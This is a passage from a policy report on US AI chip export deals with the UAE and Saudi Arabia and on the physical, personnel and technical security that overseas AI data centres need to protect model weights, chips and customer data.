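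Other proposals would expand what the group does. The Atlantic Council wants a fund for refineries in mineral-producing countries, an agreement that lets skilled workers move between members, and common standards that would make American AI products easier to sell abroad. In *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, Bean also considers the current arrangements insufficient. A US Senate committee has called for a State Department strategy that covers Pax Silica, but this is not yet a legal requirement.

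Chinese state media take the initiative more seriously than some of its Western critics. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. The criticism fits the November group better than the wider membership, which includes Kazakhstan and Paraguay. The criticism also gives some members reason to be cautious, because many trade heavily with China and still need its minerals.

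Membership gives countries no right to American chips, which is the main limitation for those that want to build data centres. Members can get "concierge" help buying US AI products, but BIS still decides on licences. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and four days later BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going there. Qatar also signed the declaration, but its access to chips depends on the separate agreement it reached with the Commerce Department eight days later.

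## What have the agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia delivered?

The UAE offers the fullest record so far of what an early partnership produces, from the removal of Chinese equipment in 2024 to the first finished buildings of a five-gigawatt campus in December 2026. Those buildings will provide 4% of the campus's planned capacity. Saudi Arabia's agreement came later, and much less is public about what the country has received.

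### Microsoft's investment in G42

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In November 2023 the New York Times reported on G42's ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). US officials were already pressing the company, and according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), G42 reached an understanding with BIS during 2023 to cut back its presence in China or face possible penalties.

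G42 gave up its holdings in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, in February 2024. Two months later, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud, and promised to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. According to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024), Microsoft would get much of its money back through G42's cloud fees. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, helped broker the deal and said that nobody could be "both in China's camp and our camp" on emerging technology.

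L'Orient Today's *Despite US demands, Abu Dhabi struggles to distance itself from Chinese tech*, citing the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Microsoft officials were present when G42 had Huawei equipment dismantled and thrown away.

Microsoft and G42 also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite the name, it is a contract between the two companies, drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. It commits them to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks. If G42 broke the contract, Microsoft could presumably take action, but US officials would have to rely on export licences. US officials approved the export of advanced chips for Microsoft's UAE operations in December 2024, according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024).

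### What the governments announced in May 2025

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a much larger project in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile campus with five gigawatts of capacity, starting with one gigawatt. At 50,000 leading chips per 100 megawatts, the full campus would hold about 2.5 million chips.

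That would take five years of imports at 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. The annual figure comes from unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by KSL, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The governments' announcements gave no chip numbers. Electricity could also limit the project. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

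Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt cluster within the campus (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*). G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The governments reserved the whole campus's compute for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that American companies would operate the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services throughout the region.

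The published text of the governments' agreement is only a few paragraphs long. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the two sides agree that the campus will meet "robust US security standards," which the text doesn't list, and that a working group will start monitoring progress within 30 days.

In return, the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The commitment supports an earlier Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

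The matching promise is worded too loosely to check easily. If an Emirati fund bought 5% of a four-gigawatt site in Texas, the two governments could count that as 200 megawatts or as four gigawatts. The investment totals also vary widely. The White House put Emirati direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023, while BIS valued it at more than $1 trillion in a July 2026 rule. New projects are unlikely to explain such a jump, so the later figure probably includes pledges or other financial holdings.

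Saudi Arabia launched Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, in the same week. Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. The White House counted $600 billion of Saudi investment commitments alongside the Emirati ones.

### From announcement to working chips

Even a licence doesn't show that the chips have arrived. US law keeps most export licence information confidential, so the public record depends on what governments and companies choose to disclose.

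| Deal | Announced | Licensed | Shipped | Running in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | $15.2 billion of spending, 2023–2029 | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s in September 2025, on top of earlier licences | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s under the earlier licences; later deliveries not public | Cloud and AI services, already in use by November 2025 |
| UAE campus, including Stargate UAE | 5 gigawatts, of which Stargate is 1 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025; approved buyers exempt since July 2026 | Not public | Two buildings for 200 megawatts finished and starting tests |
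| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Up to 500 megawatts with Nvidia | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 | Not public | No public figure for the licensed chips |

Microsoft has disclosed the most. In November 2025 it reported that licences from the Biden administration had allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the UAE. The Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in September 2025, as newer GB300 chips.

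An A100 scores about 5,000 TPP and a GB200 about 40,000, so one GB200 equals eight A100s. If Microsoft converted its chips in roughly this way, the new licences covered only about 7,500 GB200s, enough for a 15-megawatt data centre. Microsoft was already using its Emirati data centres to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so its part of the partnership is working.

The U.S. Department of Commerce did not authorise chip purchases by G42 and Humain until November 2025, six months after the announcements. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. That many chips would use about 70 megawatts, or roughly a third of the Abu Dhabi campus's first 200 megawatts. Humain's allowance was almost twice the first delivery that Nvidia had described. G42's allowance and Microsoft's new chips together were less than a tenth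 of the reported 500,000 chips a year.

Construction has kept close to its timetable. In June 2026 TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* reported that the first phase should be operational by the end of the year. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that two buildings were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and other equipment before customers use it. G42's subsidiary Khazna is about to hand over a separate 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026).

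The other 4.8 gigawatts may not be built on the same site. After Iran's strikes in March 2026, planners began to redesign the campus as a network of smaller, better protected sites across the country, according to Reuters reporting cited in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect cost and timing. Contractors are nevertheless preparing for the next phase at the original campus.

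### Approved buyers without licences

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences from the most important buyers of AI chips in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists those it exempted:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
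- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or a place on the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days whether to add an applicant. BIS also promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm.

The exemption was due in good part to the war with Iran. BIS cited the UAE's "key role" in the US campaign, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presents easier access to chips as a reward for that help. BIS also praised the UAE's export controls and noted that a BIS export control officer is stationed there. But military help against Iran is weak evidence that a data centre in Abu Dhabi checks its customers properly.

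*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only member of its new export group outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate their rules on sensitive goods. Saudi Arabia is not in the group, so Humain must keep applying for licences.

The main condition on G42 and Core42 is the April deadline, by which BIS expects them to become US companies or apply again for approval. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "become US companies". The phrase could mean moving the headquarters, selling a majority of the shares, or something else. G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, but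 a small sale would leave control in Abu Dhabi.

With an American head office, G42 might also claim the November rule's exemption for US-based companies that build in Malaysia, Brazil and the three other newly restricted countries, even if it remained Emirati-controlled.

The July exemption applies only if the final recipient and every "end user" of the chips are on the list. Cloud customers probably don't count as end users, given BIS's long-standing view of rented computing, so Core42 could import chips without a licence and rent them to a bank in Dubai. The November limit on rentals to Chinese companies should still apply to Core42, because BIS did not exempt approved buyers from its restrictions on particular uses and customers.

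### Which security conditions are public

The governments and companies have disclosed the subjects of their security commitments more often than the commitments themselves.

| Agreement | Public | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| G42's understanding with BIS, 2023 | Press accounts of a promise to cut back in China | The text and how BIS checked compliance |
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | The subjects, such as physical security and customer checks | The detailed clauses and any audit results |
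| US and UAE, May 2025 | Customer checks, measures against diversion, compute reserved for approved providers | The security standards and the test for approving a provider |
| Licences for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | The existence of "rigorous security and reporting requirements" | The requirements |
| UAE exemption, July 2026 | The approved buyers, the expiry date, the limits that still apply | Any security measures those buyers promised in return |

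US officials linked chip exports to security in the talks. UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*, which reproduces a State Department statement, describes discussions on the export controls, investment screening and other protections needed to "unlock" chip exports. It is not known how demanding those protections are.

The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called the terms of the November 2025 licences vague and urged the Commerce Department to publish them. Officials have good reason to withhold details of a site's guards and network defences, which would help an attacker, but they could safely publish which customers a site must turn away and who audits it. Saudi Arabia's neighbours would then know what to offer, and Congress could judge whether Humain had accepted the same terms as G42.

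### The case for the deals

Supporters argue that the deals drew the Gulf away from Chinese suppliers. Lim reports that a White House official defended Microsoft's investment to Fortune by saying it had pushed Huawei out of G42. The dismantled equipment makes this the best-documented success of the policy, but it was limited to one company. L'Orient Today describes Huawei as a major 5G and cloud provider in the Gulf, and Huawei was exhibiting in Dubai six months after the Microsoft deal.

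The same argument is weaker for the 2025 campus. Huawei could not have spared enough chips for even the first 200 megawatts, so the UAE's main alternative to a deal with the United States was to build less.

Supporters also point to American operators' control over who uses the chips, which applies to Microsoft's sites and to the plan for Stargate UAE. However, the Commerce Department issued the November 2025 approvals to G42 and Humain as buyers, and the July rule lets G42 and Core42 receive chips directly. Neither the approvals nor the rule publicly requires an American operator for those chips. Lutnick's promise therefore covers only part of what the Gulf companies can buy.

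The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the framework a "gold standard" for protecting chips, models and data, and stresses that the UAE is investing hundreds of billions of dollars in both countries. Outsiders can't test the "gold standard" claim because most of the security terms are unpublished.

### Ties to China

Axios reports that in 2024 the House Select Committee on the CCP found that G42 had "extensive ties" to Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research. G42 says it has since sold its Chinese holdings and removed the Chinese hardware. Both steps were costly and at least partly visible. Business relationships are harder to inspect, and a former partner could return as a cloud customer under another name.

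Officials in the Trump administration had argued over whether G42 might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the July rule removes the occasion for that debate, because nobody has to review a licence any more. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some criticism of the rule "inaccurate" and argued that the rule would strengthen AI security. His company benefits directly from the rule, so his assurance is weaker evidence than an independent audit would be.

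### Authoritarian hosts

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies that ban political parties, and both could use AI to watch their own people. CRN's *Microsoft To Invest $1.5B In UAE AI Developer G42* cites the New York Times, which linked G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and other executives to DarkMatter, an Emirati hacking and cyber-intelligence firm.

Microsoft says its agreement with G42 covers responsible AI as well as security. The agreement gives Microsoft a basis for refusing a customer, but it doesn't apply to chips that a ministry owns. The July rule allows Emirati government agencies to buy their own chips, with no published condition on domestic surveillance.

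A better reply is that withholding American chips might not prevent the abuse, because a surveillance system can run on a few hundred chips, which Huawei could supply. The objection to large shipments is stronger, because only American companies can deliver them and they would let a government analyse far more data.

### Conflicts of interest

The most politically damaging objection concerns President Trump's family business. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the July rule.

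The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters, but the rule lists other reasons for favouring the UAE, including defence cooperation, trade and Iran. Part of this policy began under the Biden administration, which named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and licensed Microsoft's first chips there.

That history explains closer relations with the UAE better than it explains the special treatment of MGX. BIS covered MGX in one sentence and gave no reasons. Because the security agreement is unpublished, the public can't see whether G42 and MGX met the same standard as a company with no link to the president's family, which makes the suspicion harder to dispel.

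### What the conditions achieved

The early conditions on G42 worked because they were specific and the company wanted something in return. It gave up its Chinese holdings before Microsoft invested, and Microsoft's staff could watch the Huawei equipment being removed. But these were one-off tasks, while customer checks and chip counts have to continue for as long as the data centre runs. There is no comparable public evidence that these are being done.

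The 2025 talks show that delaying a licence does not always lose a large customer. G42 stayed with American technology through the six months between the announcement and its licence, and no Chinese supplier could have filled its order. This supports the argument of officials who wanted to use Nvidia's dominance to demand stronger security. It is unclear whether they obtained it, because the agreed terms are secret.

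BIS then exempted G42 five months before the campus finished its first two buildings, so BIS can no longer add new licence conditions for each later shipment. It can still remove a company from the approved list, but that is a drastic response to a missed audit or a poorly checked customer, and officials might hesitate to use it against a wartime partner.

The expiry date restores some of the lost leverage. G42 will need a decision from BIS by 6 April 2027, when the first phase may have just opened and the next will need chips. BIS could make renewal depend on independent audits and published customer rules. With Humain, BIS can revise the terms each time the company applies for a licence, so it doesn't need to wait for a deadline.

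## What security does an overseas AI data centre need?

An AI data centre needs to protect its chips, the weights of the models it runs, its customers' data and its ability to keep working. The security terms of the Gulf agreements are mostly secret, but the threats to a site like the Abu Dhabi campus are well known, and so are most of the defences.

A stolen chip is valuable to a buyer who can't get an export licence. Brookings notes that thieves could smuggle a standalone chip such as the H100, while the Cerebras WSE-3, a chip about the size of a dinner plate, is much harder to steal. The owner should discover a missing chip at the next count, but a developer may never notice that someone has copied its model weights, because the originals stay in place. Nobody can get the copy back.

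The thief also avoids most of the cost of the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, then a leading model. Running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. A thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

Customer data might include patient records or a bank's transactions. Interruptions are also a concern because they are expensive. A five-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business in 2021 cost $34 million in revenue, according to *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025).

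The attackers differ in what they want and what they can do. Criminals mostly want money, from a ransom or from reselling chips. Insiders already have a pass or a password. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) cites industry surveys in which insiders caused five times as many breaches as outsiders, though this counts incidents regardless of severity. Rival states, above all China, can spend years on a single target. The host state may be friendly, but its police and courts can legally force access.

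### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed more than 30 experts on AI and security. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from tricking an employee out of a password to an armed break-in, and estimated which attackers could use each one. They sorted defences into five security levels (SLs), each of which includes all the defences in the levels below it.

| Level | What it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
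|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | Weights kept only on servers, guarded buildings, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
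| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond criminals but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may not consider them. Strength in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another, so excellent software security won't help if a technician accepts a bribe.

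The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but not on the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. There is little evidence to settle the disagreement because most state operations never become public. RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights, so a site could reach SL4 and still lose power for a week.

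Developers generally don't disclose which level their sites reach. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still stored weights on their laptops, which falls short even of SL2.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that worked with security officials from OpenAI and Anthropic, published a first draft of an SL5 standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make the level achievable by 2028 or 2029. It plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. IFP has also published a proposal from the RAND team for a national "sprint" towards SL5. If US officials demanded SL5 from a foreign site today, they would be asking for a level of security that no commercial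 site is publicly known to have.

### What BIS required of approved data centres

The most detailed public list of US security conditions for foreign sites is BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. BIS added it to the export regulations in January 2025 for data centres with validated end user (VEU) status. When the status became available in October 2024, applicants only had to describe their own arrangements for things such as staff access, cybersecurity and network design, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

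The January 2025 text required sites to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified US government data, plus nine further controls. An accredited outside assessor had to certify each site every year.

A site that met all these conditions would probably reach SL3 on RAND's scale, with some features of SL4. RAND includes FedRAMP High among its SL4 measures, and BIS also limited how fast data could leave any system with access to the weights. But BIS did not require confidential computing, limits built into hardware or four independent layers of defence.

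Probably no site ever had to meet the full list. Nixon Peabody (2024) noted that BIS had named no approved data centres when the status first became available. BIS then abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which had introduced the conditions, eight months before the main security requirements were due to take effect. The text was still in the regulations in August 2026, but the conditions for storing weights depended on an export classification that, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed in November. The list is therefore a better guide to what US officials considered adequate in 2025 than to what sites do now.

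### Guards, staff and equipment

Guards and locked doors prevent theft and tampering. BIS required approved sites to have either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, and banned windows in the main server areas. Small devices can be as dangerous as intruders. For example, RAND describes a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. RAND's SL3 therefore includes regular sweeps for unauthorised devices, and SL4 bans devices near the weights.

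None of this stops people who are allowed inside, so operators also vet their staff. BIS required an escort for anyone entering who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country. Former employees of companies from those countries needed extra checks. Operators also had to run a programme to detect insider threats.

Vetting can reveal a suspicious past, but it can't predict who will later accept a bribe or give in to a threat, so data centres also need to limit what any one person can do. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to be present in the most sensitive areas and two to approve critical operations on the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure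 whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

The American Security Project points out that no US federal rule requires background checks for everyone who works in AI data centres. BIS's conditions would have required more of a site in India than federal law requires of many sites in Virginia.

Equipment can also be compromised before it arrives. Operators can buy from trusted suppliers, inspect deliveries and test parts for signs of tampering. BIS required approved companies to stop depending on Chinese AI chips, advanced Chinese network equipment and products on the US telecoms blacklist. The companies also had to work with the chip supplier on a plan to track shipments and prevent theft in transit.

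These conditions leave a lot of other equipment uncovered. American technology companies regularly buy circuit boards and liquid cooling equipment from China, according to the American Security Project. A hidden flaw in a cooling controller could shut down a hall full of chips, even if it didn't expose any model weights. Even careful inspection can't prove that a complex component has no hidden flaws, which is one reason RAND's higher security levels include several independent defences.

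### Separating tenants and isolating networks

Operators can keep customers apart with software, separate servers, locked rooms or separate buildings. Software is the cheapest option and the weakest, because a flaw can let one customer see another's data. BIS required companies to store advanced model weights on devices that no other organisation used. The requirement would have protected the weights from many software flaws, but another company could still have rented the adjacent rack.

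A stronger measure is an "air-gapped" network, which has no connection to the outside world, so a hacker in another country can't log in. An attacker needs an insider, an infected device or a way to read signals that leak from the equipment. Lee describes such "side-channel" attacks, which can use a computer's sounds, fan power or electromagnetic field to learn what it is doing.

Thiergart and colleagues propose an isolated network for research, with smaller "weight enclaves" inside it. Only tested and signed code could run in an enclave, and each enclave would have to fit within a single site. Traffic between sites on the wider network would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one would not expose the data.

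Isolation has major drawbacks. A developer can't air-gap a public chatbot, because the chatbot needs a connection to its users. Training across several sites would also become much harder, because large data transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives. BIS's conditions didn't require isolation.

### Limits on copying weights

The weights of a leading model can take up a terabyte or more, far more than a chatbot answer, so an operator can make them slow to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. Under BIS's conditions, operators had to set such a limit for every connection through which someone might reach the weights. If the permitted rate would still let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers.

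The threshold is low. Copying one terabyte over six months takes a rate of only about 63 kilobytes a second:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

A model that writes 100 words a second produces roughly 600 bytes a second, so about 100 answers at once would reach that rate. Any popular chatbot would exceed it many times over. A rate limit is therefore much more useful for a site with a small research team than for one that serves the public, where the operator has to rely more on the narrow interface and on alarms for unusual transfers.

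RAND's experts disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and inexpensive to apply, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. The calculation suggests that both groups could be right, but about different sites.

Rate limits also don't prevent "distillation", in which a customer uses a model's answers to train an imitation. They don't protect research ideas either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of the techniques behind a model.

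### Encryption keys and confidential computing

A developer can encrypt its weights and keep the keys in another country. Thieves who steal the disks, or local police who seize them, then get files they can't read. After a break-in or a dispute, the developer can also withhold the keys, which prevents the site from loading the model again.

Keeping the decryption keys elsewhere protects model weights in storage. But chips normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so anyone who controls a running server may still be able to read them from its memory.

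Confidential computing processes data inside a protected part of the chip that even the server's administrator shouldn't be able to read. Before it receives any sensitive data, the chip produces a signed report showing what code it is running. The developer's system checks this report and releases the decryption key only if it recognises the chip and approves the code.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw the technology as an important next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged that it wasn't ready for production use. Thiergart and colleagues describe gaps that remained in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on a secure area in the server's main processor, so a flaw in that area could undermine the protection. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to get data out.

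The most serious gap for overseas sites is that chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks. A host government could take a server to a laboratory and spend months examining it. Confidential computing therefore offers better protection against a dishonest administrator or a remote hacker than against the host government.

Better designs exist, such as Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require the AI chip to trust the main processor. But new security features take years to reach commercial chips, and a data centre operator can't add them to chips it already owns.

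### Customer screening and incident reports

The operator of a well-guarded site can still rent chips to the wrong customer. Operators can check who a customer is, who owns it and what it plans to do, then keep records of how it uses the chips. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed such checks for US cloud companies, similar to those banks run on account holders. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) describe the proposal as effectively dead.

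The Bureau of Industry and Security revived part of the idea with the ownership checks in its November 2026 rule. The earlier VEU conditions were broader in that they also made the operator responsible for preventing uses such as unlawful surveillance and censorship.

A front company with convincing papers can pass an identity check, so operators also need to look for activity that doesn't fit the customer, such as a small online shop running thousands of chips for a month. Encrypting data even during processing protects customers' privacy, but it also makes such activity harder to spot. The operator can still see how much compute a customer uses, but not what the customer is computing.

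Reporting a security incident promptly can limit the damage. A developer that learns of a break-in can replace its keys and warn other sites with the same equipment, although it can't recall stolen weights. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires applicants for VEU status to submit a plan for identifying, investigating and reporting incidents. BIS also gave approved companies 30 days to report the theft or loss of chips in transit, which is long enough for stolen chips to cross several borders.

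Reporting is patchy in the United States as well. The American Security Project found that companies rarely disclose physical intrusions at data centres because no rule requires them to. The public record probably understates how often intrusions happen, both there and abroad.

### What changes abroad

Most of these measures would also be sensible at a data centre in the US, but abroad they depend on people, laws and suppliers that the US government has less influence over.

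#### Local staff

A site needs technicians who live nearby, and the operator may have to vet them using foreign records. In South-east Asia, where Chinese technology companies are large employers, many experienced candidates have probably worked for one. An operator that excludes them all may struggle to fill its shifts, and might break local employment law. BIS's approach of extra checks for these candidates is more practical than a ban, but someone must judge which of them still have ties to their old company.

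Contractors are another security risk. Shah and Feldman note that short-term local workers often replace servers and carry out routine maintenance. They may enter the building only a few times, but one visit could be enough to plant a device. Escorting contractors at all times reduces this risk, provided the escort understands what they are doing.

#### Local law

Brookings warns that host governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies have their own laws and interests. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal model weights in secret. It adds that protecting weights is significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil.

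BIS told approved companies to have procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, but a company can't lawfully use force to stop the police. It can make a seizure less useful by keeping the encryption keys abroad and giving no local employee the power to release them. The host government could still keep the chips and stop the service.

Promises between governments are therefore as important as technical measures. BIS required a formal arrangement with the host government before it would approve a "national" VEU. Such an agreement could limit searches or require the two governments to consult first. It would offer less protection against a secret operation, because the host could break its promise undetected.

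#### Shared buildings

Many companies rent space in a building shared with other tenants, an arrangement called colocation. A Chinese company could rent racks in the same hall as an American one. Shah and Feldman describe how an employee or technician with regular access could plant a listening device or replace an ordinary part with an altered one. The attacker would not need to break through the American company's network defences.

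Colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres worldwide but only about a fifth of computing capacity, according to Shah and Feldman. Shared sites must therefore be much smaller than average, and the danger from sharing is greater for a modest site in Kuala Lumpur than for a gigawatt campus with a few large tenants. Shah and Feldman explain how someone could steal model weights through a shared site but give no example of this happening.

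Tenants find it hard to choose their neighbours in this market. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are expanding in the same South-east Asian markets as American companies. Vacancies are close to zero, and landlords rarely reveal who else rents space. A tenant can ask for a locked room, its own technicians and notice of any new neighbours, but a landlord with a waiting list may refuse. Large developers can avoid the problem by renting the whole building.

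Where a buyer needs an export licence, US officials could make a separate building one of the licence's conditions, though they can't choose a foreign landlord's tenants.

#### Foreign equipment nearby

A data centre with no Chinese equipment may still depend on a local phone network or power grid that uses it. Encryption should keep the network's owner from reading the traffic, but the owner could still measure it or cut it off. A second connection through another company reduces the risk of an outage. The operator can do little about the grid beyond installing its own generators and batteries.

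The host country also has reason to worry about equipment inside the site. The American Security Project warns that attackers who control a data centre's workload could suddenly raise or lower its power demand by more than 100 megawatts, enough to threaten the surrounding grid. Securing the site therefore helps protect the country's homes and hospitals, which gives its government a reason to support strict rules.

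### One chatbot site and one research site

Suppose an American developer wants two data centres in the same partner country. One will run a public chatbot on an older model whose weights the company keeps private. The other will hold the weights of an unreleased model that could give a rival state a large advantage. The older model should be protected at about SL3, while the unreleased one needs at least SL4, and SL5 once that is achievable.

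| Measure | Public chatbot | Unreleased weights |
|---|---|---|
| Building | A locked hall, preferably with known neighbours | A separate building with no other tenants |
| Staff | Background checks, with escorts for contractors | Detailed vetting, with two people present in sensitive areas |
| Equipment | Approved suppliers and regular inspections | Inspection and testing of every part that could expose the weights |
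| Network | An internet connection through a narrow interface | No outside connection |
| Copying limits | Limits for each customer and alarms for large transfers | A low limit built into the hardware |
| Keys | Held in the United States | Held in the United States, with two people approving each release |
| Confidential computing | A useful extra defence | Required, along with strong physical security |
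| Customers | Checks on identity, ownership and unusual use | No outside customers |
| Incidents | A report to the developer within a day | An immediate report and a rehearsed shutdown |

The chatbot site has to stay available, so its operator would repair a fault quickly and keep spare capacity elsewhere. The research site can be offline for longer. At SL5, RAND would have the operator put security ahead of availability even during a serious fault, for example by refusing to connect an outside device to diagnose it.

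A site's security needs depend more on the type of model it holds than on whether it trains or runs that model. If the developer put its best model on the chatbot site, a thief there could take the same weights that the research site protects. The developer could avoid this by serving its best model only from more secure sites and sending older or smaller models to less secure ones. If the chatbot used an open-weight model, there would be no secret weights to protect, and the operator could concentrate on protecting customers and keeping the service running.

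Even the full set of measures can't guarantee the research site's safety. A determined host state could still try to attack the chips physically, and current confidential computing can't be relied on to prevent that. The developer would have to decide whether it trusted the host enough to put the weights there.

### Cost, delay and design

Security can cost little compared with the data centre itself. The American Security Project estimates that by 2030 the United States needs an extra $2 billion for cyber and physical defences at its AI data centres, which is at most 0.4% of the $500 billion or more it needs for additional computing infrastructure. However, the estimate covers only ordinary weaknesses at US sites. The $2 billion would not bring all of those sites to SL5, which could cost far more because of shielded rooms and years of hardware development. Researchers would also work more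 slowly if they had to get approval for each piece of code and carry data between sites on drives.

Better security can cost less than the delays it prevents. By Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, if it added $100 million to the cost of a 100-megawatt US site, about 1% of the site's lifetime value, it would pay for itself by preventing a little over two months of later delay. A developer that doesn't expect a forced closure or a theft may see only the extra cost, so security often needs to be a condition of the sale.

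An operator can hire more guards, tighten customer checks or move its encryption keys after a site opens, but it is much harder to shield a finished building so that signals don't leak out, add secure entrances or separate network cables that run through a shared hall. Thiergart and colleagues focus on these slower measures because, they warn, companies can't add them at short notice. They want a developer to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding that it needs to.

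A developer can keep that option open without paying for every measure at the start. It can build the walls, entrances and cable routes to a high standard and postpone the most restrictive working rules until it has weights that justify them. Whenever operators replace the chips, they can buy ones with better security features, but chip makers need to know years in advance what those features should be.

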